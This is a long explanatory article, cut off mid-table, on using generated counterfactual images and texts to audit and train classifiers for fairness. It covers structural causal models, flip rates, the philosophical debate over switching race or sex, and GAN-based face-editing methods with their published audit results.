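# Generated counterfactuals for testing and training fair models

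## What is a counterfactual input, and what does it test?

A counterfactual input is an altered version of an actual input, such as a photograph, a letter or a row in a table, that shows what the input would have been if the person it concerns had been of another sex, race or age. These and other characteristics that should not unfairly affect a decision are called protected attributes. To audit a model for fairness, researchers give it both the original and the altered version and check whether its answers differ. They also add altered versions to a model's training data, hoping that the model will rely less on the protected attribute. Researchers cannot photograph a man as he would look if he were a woman, so they need a generative model to make the altered image. A generative model is a neural network that produces new images (or, for a letter, new text).

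An audit is meant to find out whether a model would have decided differently about a particular person if that person had been of another sex or race. The question is therefore about a situation that never occurred.

### Why comparing groups of real people falls short

The easiest way to test a model for fairness is to collect real inputs, sort them by the protected attribute and compare how the model treats each group. But the groups also differ in many other ways. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits of Scandinavian and African parliamentarians, contains very few men with long hair and almost no light-skinned women with short hair. Hair length may well affect how a program guesses gender from a face. If the program makes more mistakes on dark-skinned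 women, we cannot tell from the portraits alone whether skin or hair is responsible.

Balakrishnan and colleagues then generated synthetic faces that varied in chosen attributes while the others stayed roughly constant, and tested two gender classifiers on them. Real portraits had suggested biases by gender and skin colour, but the synthetic faces suggested biases by gender, hair length, age and facial hair. The choice of test set can therefore change which attribute appears to cause the errors. The experiment does not show that the commercial systems in which an earlier study had found high error rates for dark-skinned women were unbiased, because it used other classifiers. Differences in age, lighting and pose cause the same problem in face recognition tests, so *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) varies them in the same way for every synthetic face.

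### Structural causal models and the three steps

To say what "the same person, but of another sex" means, researchers mostly turn to the structural causal model, a tool that the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop. It consists of a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and a function for each variable. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, write the function as

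$$x_k := f_k(\epsilon_k; \mathbf{pa}_k),$$

where $\mathbf{pa}_k$ stands for the direct causes of the variable $x_k$ (its "parents" in the graph) and $\epsilon_k$ for its exogenous noise, the part that the modelled causes do not explain. "Noise" is a slightly unfortunate word here. Across a population the term varies at random, but for one person it has one value, and that value carries whatever is particular to the person.

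With such a model in hand, a counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the noise from what actually happened.
2. Action: set the protected attribute to its new value, overriding whatever normally determines it.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on the attribute, using the noise from the first step.

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, describes the three steps in terms of time. The first is to explain the past, the second is to change history as little as possible, and the third is to predict the future from there.

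Take an invented example. An employer gives applicants a screening test and accepts anyone who scores 15 or more. Suppose that the score follows the equation

$$X = 10 + 4A + U,$$

where $A$ is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and $U$ is the noise. A man scores 17. Abduction gives $U = 17 - 10 - 4 = 3$. Action sets $A$ to 0. Prediction gives $X = 10 + 0 + 3 = 13$. As a woman, this applicant would have scored 13, and the employer would have turned her down.

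An auditor who changed only the entry for sex and left the score at 17 would see no difference, because sex affects the rule's decision only through the score. Comparing the man with a real woman who scored 17 does not help either. Her $U$ is 7, so she did better than he did on everything apart from the four points, and the comparison is between two different people. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) use an equation of the same kind to warn against this second, subtler mistake.

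Changing the column alone can also suggest discrimination where there is none. Suppose the employer corrects for the four points by accepting anyone for whom $X - 4A$ is at least 13. A man with a score of 16 fails because his corrected score is 12. If only his entry for sex is changed, his corrected score becomes 16 and he passes, which looks like discrimination. But his $U$ is 2, so as a woman he would have scored 12 and still failed. Although the corrected rule uses the applicant's sex, it treats both versions of him alike, unlike the original rule, which ignores sex.

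Kusner and colleagues give a more realistic version of this, in which an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars and to have more accidents. People of a certain race also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. If the insurer deletes race from its data and sets prices by car colour, it overcharges that group. In a linear model, using both race and colour removes the problem, because race accounts for the part of the colour preference unrelated to driving.

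All of this depends on the coefficient being 4. If it were 1, the man with 17 points would have scored 16 as a woman, and the employer would have accepted her. Someone has to assume or estimate the equation before the audit can start, and how far data can help with that is a hard question.

### Counterfactual fairness, flip rate and equalized odds

Kusner and colleagues turned the three steps into a fairness criterion. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's prediction, $\hat{Y}_{a}$ for the prediction with $A$ at its actual value $a$, and $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ for the prediction after setting $A$ to $a'$ and recomputing. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features $x$ and attribute $a$,

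$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every possible prediction $y$ and every value $a'$ that the attribute can take. In words, the prediction for an individual has the same distribution in the actual case and in the counterfactual one. What stands to the right of the bar is identical on both sides, and that is the important part: both probabilities concern the actual person, with the noise that this person's record implies. Where the record fixes the noise exactly, as in the example, the criterion becomes simpler. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, prove that a predictor then satisfies it precisely when it gives the same answer for each individual and that individual's counterfactual.

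A weaker criterion would require only that the average prediction stay the same if everyone's attribute changed. Kusner and colleagues object that a model could meet it while treating half the population much worse and the other half much better because of the attribute.

A model is sure to meet the full criterion if it predicts only from things that the attribute does not cause, including the noise. Kusner and colleagues tested this approach on a survey of 21,790 American law students. They predicted each student's admission test score and earlier grades from race and sex, kept the residuals (the part left over, which is abduction again), and used only those to predict first-year grades. The typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894 for one that dropped race and sex but kept the scores. The fair model was therefore slightly less accurate, and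 its fairness depends on the assumed equations being right.

In an audit, the usual measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the classifier gives different answers to the original $x_i$ and the counterfactual $x_i^{\mathrm{cf}}$:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i) \neq \hat{y}(x_i^{\mathrm{cf}})\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the answers differ and 0 when they agree. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, call the same quantity counterfactual disparity. In hiring, the outcome that matters is who makes the shortlist, so *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) counts the candidates who enter or leave it when the application changes.

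The flip rate ignores direction. If a tenth of women would have received a different answer as men, the flip rate is 10 percent whether all of those women would have gained or half would have gained and half lost. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) therefore reports negative-to-positive and positive-to-negative switches separately.

A further complication is that a model that samples its answers at random can give different answers to the same input. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent, a language model that takes a series of decisions about a patient, ten times on each of sixteen invented cases without altering anything. Its decisions differed in 8.7 percent of the pairs of runs, ranging from 2.2 percent for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9 percent for urging caution with controlled drugs. For a yes-or-no decision,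 they show that the expected flip rate equals this background rate, averaged over the two versions, plus the square of the attribute's effect on the probability of a yes. Because the effect is squared, a real effect can look small. If the probability is 40 percent for one version of the patient and 60 percent for the other, single runs of the two versions will disagree 52 percent of the time, but 48 of those points would appear with no change to the patient. A flip rate close to the background rate is thus weak evidence of fairness, and Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing the direction of the changes instead. Ordinary image classifiers give the same answer every time, so their background rate is zero.

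Group fairness asks for something else: that outcomes or error rates be equal across groups of actual people. Its best-known version is equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced. With $Y$ for the true outcome, and both outcome and prediction either 0 or 1, it requires

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

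Equalized odds requires a lender to approve the same share of each group among people who would repay a loan, and likewise among people who would not. Jung and colleagues measure violations by the largest gap between the two groups' rates across all combinations of true and predicted class.

Neither criterion guarantees the other. A perfectly accurate predictor always satisfies equalized odds. Suppose the employer's record of who "did well" reflects who scored 15 or more on the screening test. The original rule then predicts the record without error and satisfies equalized odds, although it would have rejected the man with 17 points had he been a woman. Conversely, a face classifier can ignore beards and jawlines, which differ with sex, but still rely on hair length, which is only correlated with it. Changing the sex of the face does not change the classifier's answer, yet error rates may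 differ between men and women.

### What a generated edit has to do

For the screening test, the third step is a subtraction, but a photograph has no such equation. The linear equations that epidemiologists and economists use work well for single numbers, but Pawlowski and colleagues point out that they are not flexible enough for images, and replace the functions with neural networks. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) follows the three steps with two networks, an encoder and a generator. The encoder turns the photograph into a list of numbers that serves as the noise, a small causal model updates the attributes, and the generator draws a new picture from the list and the updated attributes. The encoder is needed to preserve the person's identity, because a generator on its own can produce a convincing blond face, but of a different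 person.

Some edits to text are easy, such as replacing "he" with "she". Bellibatlu and colleagues similarly swap a one-line description of the patient, and they say that this tests whether the model's output changes with that line, which is a weaker test than a causal counterfactual. A causal counterfactual may require changing other details too. An applicant's letter may mention military service, a women's football team or two years at home with a child. Some of these might have been different had the applicant been of the other sex, though people disagree about how much. Changing them while keeping the letter coherent takes a model that can generate text.

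An edit used in an audit must meet three requirements, however it is made. First, it must take effect, so that the new face looks like a woman's. An edit that barely changes the picture will rarely flip the classifier's decision, so the classifier will seem fairer than it is.

The edit must also satisfy the identity constraint, which requires everything that the protected attribute does not cause to stay the same. If the smile disappears along with the beard, a flip may be due to the smile. Features that the attribute does cause can change. Dash and colleagues give the example of age, which turns hair grey, so a valid edit from young to old may have to change the hair as well. In the screening test, $U$ stays fixed while the score changes.

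The counterfactual must also lie within the support of the data, meaning the inputs or combinations of attributes that occur with non-negligible probability. Dash and colleagues mention an earlier image generator that could produce women with moustaches, a combination outside the distribution of its training photographs. Such images may also be outside the training data of the classifier being audited. Training brings a predictor close to the best possible one only within the support, as Zhou and colleagues note, and performance can deteriorate badly beyond it. A flip in the classifier's prediction may therefore reflect the strangeness of the picture rather than the person's sex.

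These demands can conflict. If we change the sex of a light-skinned, short-haired man from the parliamentary portraits, the identity constraint requires keeping the hair short, because hair length is not a biological consequence of sex. The result is a light-skinned woman with short hair, and that collection contains almost no such women.

### Two meanings of "valid"

In fairness work, an edit is valid if it matches the stated counterfactual, meaning that the attribute and whatever depends on it have changed and the rest has not. In research on explaining model decisions, a counterfactual is a small change to an input meant to alter the prediction, and it is valid if the prediction does change. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) defines validity this way for people whom a classifier has turned down. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) has a language model rewrite a text repeatedly until the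 classifier gives the desired label, and it scores the method by its label flipping rate, which has the same formula as the flip rate above. A high rate there means that the method works, whereas in a fairness audit it counts against the classifier.

Lowering the man's score from 17 to 14 without changing his sex would be a valid counterfactual in the explanatory sense, because it turns acceptance into rejection, but it would not test how the employer treats women. For the audit, the valid counterfactual is a woman with 13 points. It would remain valid even if the employer lowered the pass mark to 12 and accepted both the man and the woman.

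## What should change when a person's race or sex is changed?

To make a valid edit of a photograph, an auditor has to sort the visible features into those that are part of the protected attribute, those that it causes, and those that tend to occur with it. An auditor cannot tell from the photograph how to sort them, and auditors who sort them differently run different tests.

### One portrait, three edits

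In a hypothetical portrait, a civil engineer stands in front of a building site. He has a square jaw, a short beard and short hair, and he wears a shirt and tie but no make-up. What would the picture look like if he were a woman?

If the man in the photo is changed into a woman, the jaw should change, whether we count it as part of sex or as an effect of sex, because hormones shape it during puberty. The beard should go too, although he chose to grow it and would be no less a man without it. Make-up, hair length and the tie are harder to decide, because men and women differ in these by convention, and many women wear make-up to work while many do not. One auditor might call these features effects of sex, because they result from what parents and employers expect of women, while another might call them mere correlates. Occupation has the least to do with the body. Fewer women than men are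 civil engineers, so one can argue that as a woman this person would probably have had another job, and the photo would have had a different background.

Some features are merely correlated with race or sex on any view. If a dataset's creators photographed women in a studio and men outdoors, the background would be correlated with sex without being an effect of it.

At least three edits are defensible:

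| Feature | Body only | Body and presentation | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jawline | softer | softer | softer |
| Beard | gone | gone | gone |
| Make-up | none | some | whatever she would wear |
| Hair length | short | longer | whatever she would choose |
| Clothing | shirt and tie | women's office clothes | whatever suits her own job |
| Occupation | engineer on a site | engineer on a site | possibly another |

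Suppose a program relies only on the tie in a portrait to guess whether someone is a manager. The body-only edit leaves the tie in place, so the program gives the same answer and passes. It fails if the auditor also changes the clothes. A program that relies only on the building site passes both tests, and fails only if the whole-life edit moves the woman to, say, a classroom. It is debatable whether that failure is unfair, since one might want such a program to respond to the workplace.

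Each edit has a problem. Changing only the body of a short-haired man in a tie produces a short-haired woman in a tie, and the training data may have few similar examples. Changing the presentation risks building a stereotype into the test, because someone has to decide, for example, that a woman engineer wears lipstick. The whole-life edit requires guessing about decades of events. Anyone who builds a set of edited portraits still has to choose what to change. For CelebA-CF, a collection of edited celebrity photographs, researchers chose which facial features to alter.

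The same choice arises in a much-discussed admissions case. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley accepted 44 percent of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35 percent of the women. The gap vanished within departments; it arose overall because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) describes how causal modellers separate a direct effect of sex on admission from an indirect effect through the choice of department. To find the direct effect, they imagine changing the sex on the application form while keeping the department, much as the first two edits keep the engineer on his building site. If they let the department change too, the gap returns.

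Intermediate choices are possible too. Phenomenal World (2019) explains that in path-specific methods, the analyst keeps only those effects of race that run along paths "deemed 'fair'". An auditor who thinks a model should be allowed to respond to occupation but not to make-up would hold occupation fixed and change make-up. This choice is a moral judgement about the model's task that the auditor cannot derive from a causal graph.

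### The objection that there is no such switch

All three edits assume that something about the engineer stays the same, as the noise $U$ did in the screening-test example. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that nothing does when race is changed. In the United States, she argues, race shapes a person's prenatal care, neighbourhood, schooling and much else, so it makes no sense to imagine someone changing race from this moment on and otherwise staying exactly the same.

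Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, who reject the conclusion, state the argument in a form that makes it easier to examine:

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if she is treated worse than others and her race causes this.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular, meaning that one can intervene on race alone and trace what follows to race.
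3. Race is a social construction, so its effects are not modular.
4. Causal models therefore cannot represent racial discrimination.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend the corresponding claim about sex with an analogy to religion. Having a pope is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so belonging to a church with a pope is not an effect of being Catholic. Individual Catholics can reject papal infallibility, but if the whole church abolished the papacy, the word "Catholic" would mean something else, and we could no longer assume that being Catholic had the same effects as before. They think sex is similar, because the view that mathematics is a subject for men is part of what it means, socially, to be a man or a woman. On this view, a diagram with an arrow from "sex" to "choice of department" wrongly treats the two as entirely separate.

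Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex is more than a bodily trait from which everything else about the category follows. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it differs from sex discrimination because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If people with attached earlobes were also steered away from mathematics and paid less, we would start to worry about earlobe discrimination, but by then the category would consist of more than a bodily trait.

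Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply the objection to counterfactual fairness and ask which theory of race would permit the switch. Sceptics think that races do not exist, so for them there is nothing to switch. Constructivists think that race is a position in a social hierarchy, which one cannot vary as if it were a trait of the individual. Only the view that race is a biological attribute would permit the switch, and Kasirzadeh and Smart regard that view as scientifically outdated. They also object that "otherwise similar" is vague. Whether a Latina woman would have been admitted had she not been Latina depends on which similarities we keep, and people with different standpoints will keep different ones.

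If the objection is sound, the second of the three steps, setting the attribute to a new value, has no definite meaning for race or sex, and neither does counterfactual fairness. A flip rate could not measure how many people would have received a different decision. Discrimination could still be common, and experiments could still reveal it. Kohler-Hausmann calls such experiments important and valuable, and disputes only the usual explanation of why they work.

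The second premise seems the weakest. Mossé and colleagues compare race to colour. Suppose a trained bird pecks at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, we can correctly say it did so because the object was crimson or because the object was red, since red is a coarser description of the same colour. We cannot change an object from red to blue without changing its exact shade, but redness still causes the pecking. Mossé and colleagues argue that race can likewise be a coarse description of many finer features and relations, so changing it means changing some of those. We should then expect the inseparability that troubled the critics.

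This answers the claim that causal models cannot represent discrimination at all, but the modeller again has to choose among the edits, by stating which finer features make up the attribute. Mossé and colleagues accept that this involves normative judgement. Under their framework, a coarse description is a good one only if the finer changes it groups together have about the same effect, which is a useful condition in an audit. The bird pecks equally at crimson and scarlet, so "red" is an adequate description. "Sex" is a poor summary of the cause for the program that relies on the tie, because that program ignores the jaw and the beard. An auditor could discover this by editing the features one at a time.

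### An image has no life history

Researchers who audit models with generated images vary a person's apparent race and gender while keeping the occupation and scene the same. Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, gave sets of such pictures, for example of a construction worker, to models that answer questions about images. The pictures came from a collection that Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, had made with an image generator.

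Howard and colleagues test only how a model's output varies with visible markers of race and gender, "taken in aggregate". They agree that one cannot switch a person's gender and keep the rest of that person's experience constant, but they consider this beside the point because they alter images, which have no upbringing.

The reply succeeds for claims about a model's sensitivity to appearance. In all research on people, we observe only one of the two outcomes, because an applicant was either Black or white when the employer decided. But an auditor can run a model on both pictures and compare its answers. If the answers differ systematically across thousands of sets, then regardless of what race is, something in the pictures causes the difference.

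An audit on Howard and colleagues' terms does not show how a program would have treated a particular person had that person been of another sex. Suppose the manager program changes its answer when the engineer appears in women's office clothes. The auditor may conclude that the program responds to those clothes, but not that the engineer would have received the other answer had he been a woman, because as a woman he might have had a different job and a different portrait. Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues defined it, concerns the person, so the audit can produce a flip rate without measuring counterfactual fairness. The program's response to the clothes still matters, because women who submit portraits do display these markers, and a model that penalizes the markers will penalize real applicants.

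Even the modest claim needs some care over which markers changed. To build their collection, Howard, Madasu and colleagues varied words in a caption, such as "Asian female doctor", and the generator determined how those words changed the face, hair and clothes. They openly define an image of a Black woman as one that a generator produced when prompted for a Black woman. This definition is clear, but it ties the result to one generator's tendencies. Averaging over many images cancels accidental differences in single pictures, but it would not help if the generator consistently gave women brighter clothes.

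The features that stay fixed also pose a difficulty, because their significance can change with the person's race or sex. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue that people do not perceive race separately from everything else. They cite psychological experiments in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black, and more likely to categorise someone in high-status clothing as white. Their subject is human decision-makers, but a model trained on pictures and text made by people could easily have learned similar associations. If so, the engineer's tie does not keep its significance when the engineer is changed from a man to a woman, because a tie on a woman is unusual. Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of a man and a woman who apply for jobs with identical résumés and in identical skirts.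 If employers prefer the woman, we cannot call it sex discrimination until we have decided what employers may fairly expect men to wear.

An auditor can thus establish that a model is sensitive to appearance without settling whether that sensitivity is wrong. For some outputs, this is easy to judge. Howard and colleagues count a difference as bias only if the output does harm or perpetuates stereotypes, and much of their audit concerns insulting or demeaning text. Most people's view of whether a model may insult someone in a photograph will not depend on their theory of gender. The judgment is much harder for a program that rates the engineer's professional appearance.

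### The name on the job application

Social scientists faced this question long before image generators existed. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés to which they had randomly assigned typically Black or typically white names. Résumés with white names received 50 percent more callbacks. Here too, the applicants were invented, so the researchers did not have to work out how a real person's life would have been different.

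Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends the experiment as a fairly clean test. The researchers changed a signal of race rather than race itself, but the result is informative because employers take the name as evidence of race. If they didn't, the experiment would show only that employers dislike certain names. On his account, race can affect hiring both through earlier discrimination that denied someone qualifications and through the employer's reaction to the application. Identical résumés test only the reaction. Similarly, an edited portrait that keeps the same building site does not test how people become engineers.

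The critics and defenders mostly agree that the experiment found discrimination, but disagree about why. Weinberger thinks the names must differ only in what they convey about race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point to studies in which Black names also triggered beliefs about social class and criminal records. One can treat those beliefs as contaminating the experiment, or as part of what employers perceive when they perceive race. Kohler-Hausmann thinks the results persuade us because we already believe that people with these résumés deserve equal treatment, whatever employers associate with the names.

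The same dispute applies to image audits, which are weaker than résumé experiments in one respect. A researcher who changes the name on a résumé leaves every other word as it was, and both names are ones that real people have. An edited face can differ from the original in thousands of pixels, and some of those changes may have nothing to do with sex or race. However, an auditor can compare a model's answers for each pair of images, while the résumé experimenters had to compare averages across many employers because an employer normally judges only one version of a résumé.

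Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend that anyone who uses such counterfactuals write down what they take the category to be, whom they consulted about it, what they held fixed and why. For the engineer's portrait, the auditor would note in a few lines beside the flip rate that "woman" here means a softer jaw, no beard, longer hair and women's office clothes, and that she kept the building site because she wanted to compare people in the same job.

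## How does a generative model edit an image counterfactually?

A generative model learns the difference between men and women from labelled photographs, so it learns every difference between the two groups in that collection, including those that an auditor wants to keep out of an edited portrait. For faces, the collection is usually CelebA, which contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Its annotators marked each one yes or no for 40 attributes, such as "Young", "Smiling", "Heavy Makeup" and "Male".

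Most methods turn the photograph into a code, a list of numbers from which a network can redraw it, and then redraw it with the attribute changed. The code plays the role of the noise $U$ in the screening test, because it should hold whatever is particular to this person. The methods differ in what else the code holds and in how they apply the new sex or race to the picture. A request for "same face, other sex" can serve as a test case, using the photograph of the civil engineer with the square jaw, short beard and short hair.

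### Moving along a direction in the space of codes

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator $G$ turns a code $z$, drawn at random, into a picture. The discriminator $D$ scores pictures. Its training raises the scores of real photographs and lowers those of generated pictures, while the generator's training pushes the other way:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))].$$

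In *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) trained such a pair on CelebA, adding a penalty that stops the scores from changing too steeply. Each code had 128 numbers, and each picture was 128 by 128 pixels. Nearby codes tend to give similar faces, so although no single number stands for age or make-up, one can look for a direction along which faces get older or acquire lipstick.

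To find it, one needs the codes of labelled photographs, and a GAN runs only from code to picture. Denton and colleagues therefore trained an encoder $E$ to recover the codes of generated pictures, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\lVert z - E(G(z)) \rVert^2.$$

The rest is simple:

1. Encode 800 photographs that have the attribute and 800 that lack it.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of codes.
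3. Take the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, scaled to length one, and call it $d$.
4. Draw the edited face as $G(z + i\,d)$, where $i$ runs from $-1$ (less of the attribute) to $1$ (more of it).

The photographs were chosen so that smiling faces and faces labeled "Male" were each equally common in both sets, to keep smiles and gender out of the other directions.

The method assumes that each attribute has one straight direction, the same for every face, that changes only that attribute. This assumption sometimes failed. The make-up direction, for example, could also add or remove a beard or change the length of the hair, because these features are correlated in CelebA. Denton and colleagues warn against interpreting such side effects as causal. If the "Young" direction changes hair colour, this does not show that the network has learned that ageing turns hair grey,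 or that grey hair causes ageing.

They used the edits to audit a classifier that detects smiles and is right about 89 percent of the time on CelebA. They generated faces from random codes, shifted each code by one unit and counted the changed answers, keeping the two kinds of change apart:

| Change to the face | "Smiling" faces that became "not smiling" | "Not smiling" faces that became "smiling" |
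|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| Heavy make-up | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| No beard | 0.8% | 11.8% |
| Goatee | 12.4% | 0.9% |
| Stubble | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| Younger | 7.0% | 2.6% |

This classifier is thus less likely to detect a smile when facial hair is added and more likely to when make-up is added. This counts as bias only if the edits left the mouth unchanged. Denton and colleagues inspected the images and thought the edits mostly did, except those along the "High Cheekbones" direction, which visibly changed the expression. They left checking this with independent raters to later work.

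The classifier's errors on real photographs show the same pattern, with 11.3 percent of smiles missed on faces without lipstick but only 4.2 percent on faces with it. Neither comparison isolates lipstick, because in real photographs it goes with many other signs of gender, and the make-up edits sometimes removed beards. The classifier clearly reacts to at least one of these features, but I would not read the row for lipstick as the effect of lipstick.

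Denton and colleagues decided against making a "Male" direction. CelebA treats gender as binary and obvious from the face, and the edit would have changed several Hollywood conventions at once, so they feared that publishing the results would endorse those conventions. The edit itself would be simple. The encoder would reduce the engineer's portrait to 128 numbers, which would hold everything the system retains about him, including his sex. The auditor would add the direction from male to female, and the generator would draw the new face.

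Each step can make the picture look less like the engineer. A colour picture of this size contains 49,152 values, so a code of 128 numbers can only approximate it. The encoder also trained only on generated faces, and nothing in its training checks that a real photograph can be reconstructed accurately from its code. Shifting the code then adds features that are correlated with being a woman in CelebA, such as long hair and make-up. Someone must also choose the size of the shift. A small one may produce only a softer-looking man, while a large one may leave little resemblance to the engineer. The audit of the smile classifier avoided reconstruction errors by starting from random codes, but this meant that it didn't test any real person's face.

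### Taking the attribute out of the code

Shifting the code is imprecise because sex is mixed up with everything else in it. *Gender Slopes* (Joo and Kärkkäinen, 2020) adapts the Fader network, whose code is meant to contain no information about the protected attribute. The decoder, which redraws the face, receives the attribute separately as a number $a$ that can be adjusted like a slider.

Here the discriminator does not judge pictures. It tries to guess $a$ from the code. Writing $G$ for the decoder, the encoder and decoder of a Fader network together minimise

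$$\lVert G(E(x), a) - x \rVert^2 - \lambda \log P(1-a \mid E(x)),$$

where $P(1-a \mid E(x))$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the wrong value, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The first term is small when the decoder restores the photograph from the code and the attribute. The second rewards codes that mislead the discriminator, which meanwhile goes on training to guess correctly. If this works, the decoder can find out the sex of the face only from the slider, so moving the slider has to change the face.

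The noise in the screening test was likewise what remained of the score after subtracting the part due to sex. But to make the code useless for guessing sex, the network must remove everything that predicts sex in the training photographs, whether or not sex causes it. If women smile more often than men in CelebA, moving the slider will also partly change the smile.

Joo and Kärkkäinen took two precautions against this. They gave the decoder further sliders for attributes such as smiling and age, and held these at their actual values during the edit. They also used a second network to find the facial skin, and kept only the changes there. The engineer would keep his short hair, tie and building site, which comes close to the body-only edit, although the method could still change make-up because it is on the skin. The method also assumes that the discriminator would detect any trace of sex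 in the code, but a stronger discriminator might detect one it missed.

For their audit, Joo and Kärkkäinen searched Google Images for 129 occupations, adding words such as "female" and "Asian" to get a more varied set of people. They collected 64,500 pictures and made more than 300,000 edited ones, then sent the pictures to image-labeling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. Each picture had seven versions from feminine to masculine, or five from Black to white, with $a$ between $-2$ and $2$. Training covered only values from $-1$ to $1$, so the faces outside that range are extrapolations, though the researchers found them natural enough.

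Each label's slope comes from a straight line fitted to how often a service used the label at each slider position, divided by the count for the neutral face in the middle. At Clarifai the slope for "receptionist" was $-0.268$, so each unit towards a masculine face reduced the label's frequency by about 27 percent of its frequency on neutral faces. Google's slope for "secretary" was $-0.14$. Labels that became more common as faces became more masculine included "film director" at Clarifai (0.342), "scientist" at IBM (0.254) and "attorney" at Amazon (0.113). The slopes for "nurse" were much closer to zero than one might expect, at $-0.073$ for Google, $-0.046$ for IBM and $-0.031$ for Amazon.

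The services generally reacted less to race, but race produced the steepest slope, $-0.69$ for IBM's label "woman orator". The negative slope means that IBM gave the label far more often to the Black versions, as it did "President of the U.S." and "first lady". Photographs of the Obamas in IBM's training data might explain this. The White versions more often received "dermatologist" from IBM and "beautiful" from Clarifai.

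The design gives strong evidence that the face makes the difference, because the rest of each picture stays the same. It is less informative about how common such bias is, since Joo and Kärkkäinen listed only labels with a slope beyond 0.03 in either direction and a p-value below 0.001. They suspect that the services learned these associations from pictures on the web. In their Google searches, 86 percent of the nurses were women and 92 percent of the chief executives were men. These results fit the explanation, but it remains a guess because the companies' training data were not public.

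### Joining a causal graph to an image generator

Suppose the auditor wants to change age instead of sex, and thinks that an older person would have greyer hair. A mask that protects everything except the skin rules this out, and a direction in the space of codes will change the hair only if the training photographs happen to encourage it. Dash and colleagues built ImageCFGen to make such consequences explicit. From a photograph $x$ with attributes $a$, it computes

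$$x_c = G(E(x, a), a_c),$$

where $a_c$ is the list of attributes after a causal model has updated it. A researcher draws the graph, and the data supply the equations. For age, Dash and colleagues drew arrows from "Young" to grey hair, a receding hairline and glasses, and estimated from CelebA how probable each of these is for younger and older people. When someone sets "Young" to no, the model updates the other three entries before the generator draws anything.

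The encoder and generator train together against a discriminator that examines triples instead of single pictures:

$$\min_{G,E}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x, E(x,a), a)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z,a), z, a)\big)\big].$$

The discriminator learns to tell apart two kinds of triple. One consists of a real photograph, the code that the encoder infers for it, and its attributes. The other consists of a generated picture, the random code behind it, and the attributes given to the generator. The two kinds become indistinguishable only if the encoder undoes what the generator does. In practice the encoder does this imperfectly, so Dash and colleagues then froze the generator and trained the encoder further to reproduce pictures and codes. With this step and a better generator, the mean squared error of the redrawn photographs fell from 0.177 to 0.103.

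The redrawn image is still not a faithful copy, so the audit compares each edited face with the redrawn original, which shares its code, rather than with the photograph. This prevents the classifier from reacting to flaws in the redrawing, but the face being tested only approximates the person photographed. When 66 people tried to pick the edited face from ten such pairs, they got 5.15 right on average, about as many as by guessing. The edits therefore look no more artificial than the redrawn originals, but they may not show the right counterfactual. Dash and colleagues prove that they do if the encoder, generator and attribute equations are all optimal and the graph and data uniquely determine the true equations. Data often cannot determine them uniquely.

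They audited a classifier trained on CelebA's label "Attractive", using 10,000 test photographs and leaving out any that already had the attribute in question. Their bias score is the share of faces that switch to "attractive" minus the share that switch away from it:

| Change to the picture | Answers that switch | Of these, switches to "attractive" | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
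| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
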